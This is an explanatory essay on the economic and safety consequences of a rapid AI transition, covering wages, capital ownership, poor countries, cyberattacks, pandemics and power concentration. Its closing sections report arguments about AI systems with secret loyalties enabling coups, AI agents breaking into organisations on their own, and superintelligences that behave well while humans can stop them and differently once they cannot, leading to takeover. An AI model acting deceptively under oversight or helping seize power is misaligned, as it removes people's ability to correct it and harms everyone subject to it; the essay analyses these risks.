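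Automation has opposing effects on wages in this model. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people, but it also moves more workers into those tasks, which pushes wages down. The amount of capital (machines, computers and buildings) determines which effect is stronger. If there is plenty, machines fill the automated tasks, labor is scarce, and wages rise. If automation outpaces capital, there are too few machines for all the automated tasks, so people compete with machines for some of them and wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

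Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- In business as usual, automation takes 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages grow nearly as fast.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before the last task goes. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
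- In the fourth, a burst of automation takes many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail that machines cannot do. Wages collapse early. Around year 9 enough capital has built up to make workers scarce again, and wages start to rise.

The last scenario is the important one for speed, because people lose wages they could have kept if the burst had been slower. Korinek writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages can fall if automation happens too quickly, even if it is never complete.

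If some tasks always remain for humans, the model also implies that wages grow fastest at a particular rate of automation. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, that rate is 9% of the remaining human tasks a year, and wages then grow by 18% a year in the long run. Faster automation slows wage growth, which drops to 6% a year when 15% of the remaining tasks are automated annually. If the automation rate exceeds 18%, capital cannot accumulate fast enough to keep up, and wages fall to the machine level and stay there. These rates are far outside anything economists have observed, so the exact thresholds mean little. The general pattern, in which faster automation helps wages up to a point and then hurts them, is more believable.

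If machines can eventually do every task, a slower transition only delays the collapse in wages, unless society decides to keep some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh consider a government that does this. In the 20-year scenario, it starts holding back automation around year 14, and wages keep growing. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output it could have had.

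An intelligence explosion in software looks like the dangerous case for workers, because automation could easily advance faster than capital accumulates. But the shortage of capital also gives workers some protection. An AI system that could do an accountant's job does not displace any accountants until somebody has enough computing power to run it, and Korinek and Suh note that scarce computing power is already slowing the spread of AI to new tasks. The jobs most at risk in the first year would be those that take very little computing power to automate.

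### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but young Americans in occupations exposed to AI are having more trouble getting hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. They follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

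Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has not adjusted much for anyone. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

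Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed the gap on interest rates instead of AI, since rates rose steeply in 2022 and made firms cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They also acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Exposed and unexposed occupations, they add, were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole difference.

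Other studies have mixed results. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites work that finds similar declines in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. This timing gives the critics some support, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found average effects close to zero up to 2024 and could rule out changes larger than about 2%. Their data stop before the more capable systems of 2025 and 2026, and averages across all ages could hide harm to young workers.

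Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the American gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, with little contribution from people leaving or losing jobs. If AI is responsible for even part of that gap, it has so far mainly hurt newcomers looking for work rather than people who already have jobs. The opposite happened when telephone exchanges were automated, because operators lost their jobs while later arrivals found other work.

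In a fairly slow transition, employers can cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. If 5% of the people in an occupation leave each year and nobody replaces them, the occupation shrinks by 40% in about ten years without any dismissals. To shrink it that much in two years, employers would have to make about three-quarters of the cuts through dismissals. The evidence from 2026 therefore understates what a fast transition would do to experienced workers, who are safe partly because employers can still adjust by not hiring.

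### Could a short transition hurt less?

Yudkowsky's early hope was that a fast transition would be over before anyone could panic. The economic version of this hope is that abundance would arrive before people had gone without wages for long. The example shows that this can be right. Suppose no new jobs appear, but goods eventually become so cheap and widely available that nobody needs a wage. If that happens when the last of the 40 jobs disappears, workers lose 400 person-years of work in the slow transition and only 40 in the fast one. Each year that abundance is delayed after the fast transition adds 40 person-years, so workers still lose less in total from the fast transition if the delay is under nine years.

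Korinek and Suh offer some theoretical support for the idea that a faster transition can be better for workers. In their main scenarios, technology stays the same apart from automation. When they let AI speed up research as well, technology improves faster and faster, and workers who earn no more than a machine still benefit because machines become so productive. Wages eventually rise rapidly along with output, within about ten years in one simulation, although their share of output falls. Similarly, in Allen's account of Britain, faster accumulation of capital might have spared workers decades of stagnant wages.

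However, this result assumes that no essential resource is in fixed supply. In a separate calculation, Korinek and Suh add one, such as land or minerals, that earns a tenth of all income. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about ten years and fall to the machine level after about 25. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but have no model that combines them, so it is an open question which would be stronger.

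Abundance would also have to reach the things that people without wages spend their money on. American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing, and cheap legal advice would not cover that. If abundance took five years to spread from computers to houses, a fast transition would still do less total damage in the example, but the jobless would have to get through those five years. Person-years are a poor measure of that hardship because they count every month without pay equally. A family with three months' savings can cope with three months without pay but may lose its home in the fourth.

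Much therefore depends on whether somebody pays people in the meantime, and that may be more likely in a sudden crisis, because job losses are harder to ignore when they happen together than when they are spread over years. The losses from Chinese imports came gradually and hit a small minority, and the federal government did very little about them. In the spring of 2020, American unemployment rose above 14% within two months, and Congress had already added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. But the government borrowed that money expecting most people to be back at work and paying taxes soon. If the jobs were not coming back, it would have to get the money from whoever owned the machines.

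## Would people and countries that own little AI or capital fall further behind?

If AI and robots could do most work cheaply, much of the money employers now pay in wages would go to the owners of the machines. About 60% of income in a modern economy goes to workers (the labour share) and the rest goes to owners of capital (the capital share). Someone who owns no stocks, land or business gets income only from the labour share.

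The economist David Ricardo raised this worry in 1821, having at first expected machinery to benefit everybody. In Paul Krugman's account, Ricardo had realised that a technology can reduce demand for labour while raising demand for capital. Wages can then fall even though the economy produces more.

### Why machines have usually raised wages

In the long run, wages rose with mechanisation. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why with the example of hammers. Extra hammers soon become useless without extra workers to use them, so their owners have to accept a lower return, while each worker's labour becomes more valuable. When the rich accumulate capital, they therefore tend to push wages up and their own returns down.

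That correction stops working once capital can produce without workers. If robots can mine, build and repair by themselves, they stay useful as their numbers grow, and their owners can keep accumulating capital. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to capital in such an economy. They don't predict when this will happen, and they accept that wages might still be high in absolute terms.

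Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998) models an economy in which machines take some jobs and make people more productive in the jobs they still have. Wages rise while machines do only a few jobs. Once machines can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers, even as the economy grows at least ten times faster than before. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined an economy run by computer copies of human minds. He thought people with investments could live very well in it, but those without assets, charity or public support would probably starve.

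Workers would also lose bargaining power. A strike works because the employer loses output, and an employer who can run the factory without staff has little reason to give in.

However, workers can earn more even if their share of output falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers get 60. If their share halves while output doubles, they still get 60. If their share halves while output quadruples, they get 120, but the owners' income rises from 40 to 280. Workers then have more money but are further behind the owners. They may not be richer in practice if the owners have bid up the price of something workers need, such as land in cities.

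### Who owns the machines

Few people own much of the capital that would become more valuable. Among American households, the richest tenth own 93% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%, according to figures that Trammell and Patel cite. About 42% of Americans own no shares, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Poorer households that have wealth often hold it in their homes. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little value from automation, since it doesn't help anyone make chips, robots or energy. They are probably right about the price, but owning a house would still help if wages disappeared, because the owner wouldn't have to pay rent.

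Small investors also find it hard to buy into young AI companies before they go public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell was less worried about this in a 2026 interview with Patel, saying that most of the value of sizeable companies was still on public markets and that even OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push it to about 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. In practice the rich save more and get better returns, so the gap would keep growing.

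AI might first reduce wage inequality, by taking over well-paid office work. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) concludes that optimists and pessimists about inequality are describing different channels through which AI affects the economy. For example, a lawyer who loses her fees may own enough shares to profit from the software that replaced her, while a cleaner may keep his job but own no shares. The gap between their wages would shrink, but the gap in their wealth would grow.

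### Would wages shrink to almost nothing?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht says he thinks Trammell and Patel have jumped to an extreme case. He accepts that AI could substantially raise capital's share of income. But for that share to reach 100%, either people must have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital must outgrow labour forever. Capital keeps outgrowing labour only if an extra machine always earns more each year than the value it loses plus the return savers demand for waiting.

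Rapid progress makes that harder, because new machines make old ones obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with 5 to 10% for capital in general. If savers want a 4% return, a $100 chip must earn $34 a year to be worth buying, while a traditional machine only has to earn $9 to $14. Albrecht therefore thinks the capital share might settle at 50, 60 or 70%.

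His objection is a good argument against the claim that labour's share must vanish. It is less reassuring for people who have only their wages, because a capital share of 70% would still halve labour's share.

Wages might also survive because people like dealing with people. In the interview with Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, suggested that patients may pay for a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis even if AI does everything else. He and his colleagues tested a related preference by asking people to bid real money for an art print. People offered much more for a unique print if they believed a person had made it. When they heard there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot, while bids for the AI-made one did not change.

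The experiment suggests that people value a connection with a particular person, which a doctor or nanny can offer more easily than an assembly-line worker. But it doesn't show how much of their income people would spend on such services. Trammell imagines a medieval Mongolian who might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses and yoghurt they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Imas agrees that this could happen again and says economists lack the data to know whether it will.

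### The "permanent underclass"

In 2025, some young people in the technology industry began to talk, half jokingly, about having only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass". They feared that anyone without capital when AI took over would never be able to earn any.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument, from an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, that people's wealth ranking would become permanent. AI would do all work, including starting companies, so nobody could move up by working. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate.

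People stuck near the bottom of that order would not necessarily be poor. If every fortune grew a hundredfold, someone with $5,000 would have $500,000, and someone with $5 million would have $500 million. Trammell similarly argues that high returns could turn small savings into a lot of consumption. At 30% a year, $1,000 becomes almost $13,800 in ten years. But those returns would not help people who have no savings, or who have to spend the $1,000 on food in the first month. The sharpest division may therefore be between people who can leave some savings invested and people who can't.

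Fear of falling into an underclass can also lead people to take bad risks. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of future wealth to make unusually bold investments, and warn that such a person "will probably go bust". That may make sense for someone who cares most about how their wealth ranks against other people's, but for a family with three months' savings, going bust would be much worse than falling behind a billionaire.

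### Whether savings would still count

All this assumes that the law still protects property after the transition. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi lists conditions that Trammell and Patel's argument needs, including an unstated one, that the world continues to support human beings at all. In *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that AI could become powerful enough to do everything while property law stayed the same, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*.

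People who own capital could fall behind even if nobody broke the law. One reader told Trammell and Patel that AIs would probably end up owning most capital. The reader argued that rapid change would keep creating new kinds of assets, which AIs would understand far better than human investors. People might then sell good assets too cheaply or buy worthless ones until their share of the world's wealth was close to zero.

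Hanson has argued that property rights can protect people who can no longer compete. He points out that workers could rob pensioners today but don't, partly because they rely on the same laws. Machines that traded with one another would also need secure property, and robbing humans might make every other owner nervous.

The comparison with pensioners is weaker than it looks, because workers expect to grow old and many of them love a pensioner, whereas an AI would not expect to become human. Humans have also broken property rules when it suited them. In 1918 the Bolsheviks cancelled the tsar's debts, and more than a million French people who had bought Russian bonds, many of them small savers, lost most of their money. Shares in AI companies would be useful if courts kept working through the transition, but would offer little protection if they didn't.

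People without capital would benefit from insecure property rights if voters chose to take part of the owners' gains and distribute them. But if an AI or a small group seized everything, people without capital would gain nothing, and people who had saved would lose their capital too.

### Countries that sell cheap labour

Some poor countries have grown rich by doing work that costs more elsewhere. A clothing company builds a factory where wages are low, local people learn to run it, and export earnings pay for better machines. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned that AI could reverse these gains. If machines replace cheap labour, poor countries earn less from the main thing they sell. Technology that saves raw materials could also lower the price of the raw materials they export, and a few companies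 in rich countries could collect most of the profits from AI.

Suppose an hour of sewing costs $30 in a rich country and $2 in a poor one. A robot that does the same work for $5 replaces the worker in the rich country, but the poor country is still cheaper. Once the robot costs $1, the poor country loses that advantage, and the company can put its factory near its customers. Poor countries might therefore feel little effect for some time and then lose an industry quickly. They could develop other industries while the robot's cost falls from $5 to $1, but that would take years in a slow transition and might take only months in a fast one.

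Michael Kremer and colleagues found that poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones only since about 2000. According to Trammell and Patel, full automation would remove the main cause of this catch-up, because a country's income would depend on its capital instead of its workers. Countries with a lot of energy might do better, and American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states. But only about 5% of the world's income comes from natural resources, and foreigners own a large part of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

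Even a modest difference in growth rates can produce a large difference in income over time. Suppose income per person is $60,000 in one country and $6,000 in another. If the poor country grows by 5% a year and the rich one by 2%, the ratio between their incomes falls from ten to five in about 24 years. If the rich country instead grows by 10%, the ratio rises to twenty in about 15 years. By then the poor country's income has roughly doubled to $12,500, but the rich country's has reached about $250,000.

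### What the IMF and the UN expect

International organisations have tried to estimate how AI will affect the gap between rich and poor countries, though none has modelled an intelligence explosion. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an IMF model of the world economy and assumes that a country's productivity gain depends on how much of its work AI could affect, how well prepared it is, and whether it can get the technology. In the more optimistic case, AI raises output after ten years by 5.4% in the United States and 2.7% in low-income countries. In the cautious case, the gains are 1.8% and 0.9%.

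Although the American gain is twice as large, the ratio of American to low-income output rises by only 2.6% over the decade in the optimistic case. A low-income country could offset that by growing about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year. On these figures, AI slightly slows low-income countries from catching up but doesn't stop them.

The gap widens more if poor countries cannot get AI. If restrictions halve the productivity gains in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China, Cerutti and colleagues estimate that output there would be about one percentage point lower on average. Better preparation narrows the gap but doesn't close it, even if every poor country catches up with the best-prepared country in its group.

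These results are weak evidence about a fast transition. In the optimistic case, world output is nearly 4% higher after ten years, whereas it eventually grows by 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's simulations of AI that can do everything. The IMF model also leaves out unemployment and the distribution of income within countries.

A United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report warns that AI could reverse half a century of narrowing gaps in income, health and education, according to UNDP's summary, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025). LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) notes that the report compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which left many regions behind. Access to technology is also unequal within countries. UNDP reports that women in South Asia are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone.

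UNDP also expects far larger gains than the IMF. It thinks AI could add about two percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific, which would raise output by about 22% over ten years, compared with the 3 to 3.5% that Cerutti and colleagues calculate for China and emerging Asia in their optimistic case. When experts disagree this much about ordinary adoption, precise forecasts of how an explosion would affect poor countries deserve little trust.

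### Could one country outgrow all the others?

RAND, an American research institute, describes a dispute over whether an early lead in AI would last. One side expects rivals to copy the leader and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies. The other thinks the leader might be able to make its advantage permanent.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how that might happen through economic growth alone. If an economy can turn its output into more AI and robots, and these produce still more output, its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

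Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy, t is time and k is a constant. Growth is then proportional to size. Suppose a country has 60% of world output and grows by 6% a year at first, while everyone else has 40% and grows by 4%. If they don't trade or copy each other, the leader has 69% after 10 years and 93% after 16. Its output becomes infinite before year 17, so the equation is useful only for showing how a small lead could widen.

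Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half. The United States might also reach that share alone, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

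The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the most serious obstacle. American AI companies would want to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and Germany would have those robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made American companies richer. Forethought thinks a small group might do so after a coup, or the United States and its allies might extend their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

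The German example is less encouraging for countries with few factories. They could offer manual labour while robots were scarce, and instructions from AI might make that labour more valuable for a time. Once robots were plentiful, these countries would have little to bargain with.

A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest could stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. Forethought presents all this as speculation, and it deliberately leaves out any forceful response by other countries.

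### Open models and falling prices

So far, AI capabilities have spread quickly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

AI prices have fallen even faster than Kurzweil's examples suggest. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell by more than 99%, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. AIDS drugs took far longer to become comparably cheap. But access to enough chips to stay at the frontier has not become cheap so quickly. Patel notes that a leading AI chip from three years ago costs more to rent now than it did then, because better models have made computing power more valuable.

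Poor countries can sometimes skip a stage of technology. Cerutti and colleagues give the example of M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that lets people send and save money by mobile phone without a bank branch. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. That is a lot for a payment system, but Kenya is still poor, so skipping one stage did not make up for everything else it lacked. Cerutti and colleagues also mention DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly built an advanced model with less computing power than its rivals. But China has far more engineers and chips than Kenya, so DeepSeek's success shows only that a follower with those resources can catch up.

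### Would a four-month lag stay small?

If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, a four-month lag would put someone as far behind as a lag of about 40 months does now. That would be like competing in late 2026 with a model from the summer of 2023, when GPT-4 was the best available.

The lag might shrink as progress sped up. If followers also used AI to work ten times faster, they could close the gap in about 12 days, and their models would be no further behind in quality than they are now. But they would probably have fewer chips and weaker AI than the leader, and a training run can take months. Followers also learn from what leaders release. Forethought notes that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. If a leader kept its best model to itself for three months, and followers needed another four to copy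 it, they would be seven months behind. With progress ten times faster, that would equal 70 months of progress at the old pace.

Governments might also decide to slow the spread of AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that open models leave American companies only about four months to sell an exclusive product. He doubted that Americans would be happy with this.

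For people who only use AI, a four-month lag is not very harmful. A clinic in Kenya with a four-month-old model would still see its tools improve ten times faster than before, four months later than a hospital in Boston. The lag matters much more for companies that compete with each other. A software company in Nairobi would lose customers to an American rival whose product was ahead by 40 months of progress at the old pace, and by the time the Nairobi company had the same model, the rival would have a newer one.

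The leader could also use its head start to buy or build things that others could not copy later. Forethought considers a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months. After four months it would have only $16 trillion, or 4% of what the others have. To overtake them within four months, its capital would have to double about every two weeks. Forethought originally expected doubling to take about a year after AI could do all human work, but it now thinks much faster growth is plausible after an intelligence explosion in software.

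A company with a four-month lead is therefore unlikely to end up owning most of the world, but it could have enough time to take over a software market. Open models would make it harder for AI companies to keep all the profits. Imas compares this to electricity, where most of the benefits went to users instead of power companies. But if everyone can download the same model, income goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as chips, power stations and land. Unemployed workers could therefore have free access to the best AI and still be unable to pay their rent.

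## Would the unprepared be hit harder by the dangers of superintelligence?

Someone who falls behind economically is still alive, and may even be richer than before. Other dangers of an intelligence explosion could kill people or put them permanently under someone else's control. These dangers would harm unprepared people more than others only if some kind of preparation works and some people lack it.

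### Computer attacks and engineered diseases

AI may help computer defences keep pace with attacks, but Chan and colleagues warn that vaccines could fall behind viruses, because AI can speed up vaccine design more than manufacturing and injections. During the Covid pandemic, Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but the United States did not authorise the vaccine until December. Designing it instantly with AI would have saved two days out of eleven months. AI might also have shortened the trials, though researchers would still have had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease.

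At the peak in 2021, the world gave about 40 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine a day. At that rate, giving 8 billion people one dose each would take 200 days. An epidemic that started with 1,000 infections and doubled every five days would reach about a billion in 100 days if nothing slowed it. AI could make this worse if, as Chan and colleagues warn might happen, systems capable in biology appear before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

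Some defences work before anyone has identified the virus. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, installing ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, and building systems to detect new diseases. They think that without very substantial preparation, a single release of the worst engineered pathogens could kill most people on Earth. A government that waits until the epidemic starts to order masks will be bidding against every other country, and may not get enough for the nurses and water engineers who keep hospitals and taps running.

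### Organisations with weak defences

Computer defences can keep up with AI only if somebody installs them. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that most organisations, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", are too slow. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second check besides the password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

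This neglect has often been a reasonable risk. Attacks required skilled labour, few people had the skills, and some of those feared prison, so most vulnerable organisations were never attacked. An attack on a dental practice that costs $5,000 in labour and brings in $1,000 on average isn't worth carrying out. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the practice becomes a target even though nothing about it has changed. Murphy and Stone also expect attacks to come sooner after a flaw becomes public, so slow organisations would have to fix flaws faster than today's best ones do.

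Catching up can take years. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had spent two years trying to modernise its security but had still missed several of its main goals when thieves took the personal data of about 147 million people in 2017. Two years is longer than the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that one company does not prove a trend, but they add that security specialists are already scarce. If thousands of organisations try to hire them after the same wave of attacks, most will have to wait.

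AI will make software flaws easier to find and repair, but a shortage of repairs is rarely the problem. Software makers met the deadline set by Google's Project Zero team for fixing 96.9% of the previously unknown flaws it reported to them. Many attacks succeed because an organisation has not installed an existing repair. A small firm's best chance may be to rent its software from a large company that updates it automatically, which gives the firm defences it could not build itself.

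Careful people can still suffer from an organisation's weak security. In 2021 a cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, set off panic buying of petrol in the American South. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted hospitals in England, and patients could lose appointments however good their own passwords were. Organisations rarely pay for this kind of harm, so Murphy and Stone want people to be able to sue organisations that lose data through negligence. They also want governments to subsidise security checks for small firms, which may not know they could be sued.

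Murphy and Stone's forecast of many more attacks rests mainly on reasoning about costs. The breaches at Australia's Medicare portal and Hugging Face show that AI agents can break into real organisations on their own, but they are weak evidence for the forecast because neither involved a criminal seeking profit.

### Early warnings and late vaccines

Natural disasters provide a rough measure of how much preparation helps. allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives* (2026) reports a United Nations comparison in which disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower, and 3.2 times fewer people are affected, in countries with substantial or comprehensive warning systems than in those with limited or moderate ones. The previous year, *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025), from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), gave a similar result, with mortality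 nearly six times lower.

Warnings probably deserve only part of the credit, because countries with good warning systems also tend to be rich, with stronger houses, better roads and more ambulances. According to Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana*, Europe and Central Asia have the most complete systems, while the least developed countries score lowest. The UN's headline figures do not adjust for income, and Europa Press reports that the UN calls the relationship a strong correlation.

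Bangladesh is better evidence, because it improved its defences while it was still poor. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there. Cyclone Sidr, which was roughly as strong, killed about 3,400 in 2007 by the official count, although the population had doubled. Between the two storms, the government built shelters and organised tens of thousands of volunteers to spread warnings. Knowing about the 1970 storm did little for people who had nowhere to go. By one estimate, about 90% of those in its path knew it was coming, but only about 1% took refuge in a strong building.

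People also need to get a warning in time and know how to respond. When an earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first message within ten minutes, and Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, who knew to move to higher ground. Few people would know what to do if they heard that an intelligence explosion had begun. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, said of countries with few weather stations, "We cannot warn people about what we cannot see." Outsiders likewise cannot warn people about research they cannot see inside AI companies.

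Covid vaccines are a closer parallel to an AI-era epidemic, because a defence existed but some countries had to wait for it. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with under 10% in low-income countries. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, and that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. Sam Moore and colleagues (2022) estimated that 1.3 million more would have survived if countries had shared doses according to need instead of wealth.

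Both estimates come from models. Rich countries had bought most of the early doses, and India stopped exporting vaccines during its own epidemic in 2021. Shortages were only part of the problem, because some poor countries also lacked staff and refrigerators, or had many people who did not want the vaccine. Faster vaccine design would not have solved any of these problems.

Covid mostly kills old people, which helped poor countries because they have relatively few. The 1918 influenza killed many people in their twenties and thirties, and an engineered virus might do the same, so a late vaccine could hurt a young population more than it did during Covid.

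A high score for preparedness did not guarantee a good result either. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the country best prepared for an epidemic, and more than a million Americans then died of Covid. When Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) allowed for age and unreported deaths, however, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality.

### Ruling without other people's help

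Until now, every ruler has needed other people's cooperation. A dictator needs soldiers to guard him, officials to collect taxes and engineers to run the power grid, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet government wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on the third day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove this check. If AI systems that obey one person do the work of the army, the police and the civil service, that person can ignore everyone else's refusal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns about AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders instead of the law, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems. An intelligence explosion would increase the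 last danger, since whoever was slightly ahead could soon be far ahead.

Chan and colleagues expect the problem of rulers who can do without people to arise in the longer run. Governments would have to automate a great deal first, and robots take time to build even if software improves very quickly. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could seize power before AI systems could do so on their own, because a takeover is easier when AI helps people who are already powerful. A superintelligence that arrived later might not be able to restore the balance of power, since the people who had seized power would control it.

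People without a say would lose their bargaining power first. Someone with no vote, shares or lawyer can still strike, refuse to fight, or join a crowd too large to arrest. None of these would work well against a government that needed no workers and used machines as police. People with money and powerful friends would have other ways to protect themselves, at least for a while.

However, powerful people would also be obvious targets for a new dictator, who has more to fear from a general or a rich rival than from a farmer. Stalin's purge of 1937 and 1938 killed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals, though most of the people his police shot were far less important. Money is little protection against a ruler who can confiscate it, and a second passport helps only if the ruler has no power abroad.

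Such a regime could also last much longer than past dictatorships. Human supporters age, quarrel and change their minds, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler could keep replacing his AI systems with fresh copies of a loyal one. A ruler that rich could keep everyone comfortable while spending little of his wealth. People would then depend on his goodwill for everything, much as Worley's unenhanced humans would have depended on the Sysop's.

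### If humans lose control

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line. They cannot tell from those numbers what the system will pursue later.

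Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugary food helped their ancestors survive. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste but provide no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to develop similarly strange preferences that only loosely resemble what its training rewarded. Keeping humans alive would rarely be the best way to satisfy these preferences, since people use resources and might build a rival superintelligence. Developers could not learn from the mistake, because nobody would survive it.

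If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would kill everyone, from isolated peoples in the Amazon to engineers in San Francisco. No private preparation, such as savings, farmland or a bunker, would help, so the unprepared would not be hit harder than anyone else.

It could still be unfair. Most of the victims would have had no say in how much risk to accept. People in poor countries would also lose more years of life on average, because they are younger. The median age is about 16 in Niger and about 49 in Japan.

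Many AI researchers are less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that losing control of AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI systems learn largely from human writing, and that developers can test weaker systems before building stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system may behave well while humans can stop it and differently once they can't, so success with weaker systems may be misleading.

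Some critics hope that even a slightly kind superintelligence would leave the Earth alone, because the planet receives so little of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a man with $170 billion will not give a stranger $77 just because it is a similarly tiny share of his fortune. He is right that a sacrifice being small is not a reason to make it. But some billionaires do give money to strangers, so the disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would care about people at all.

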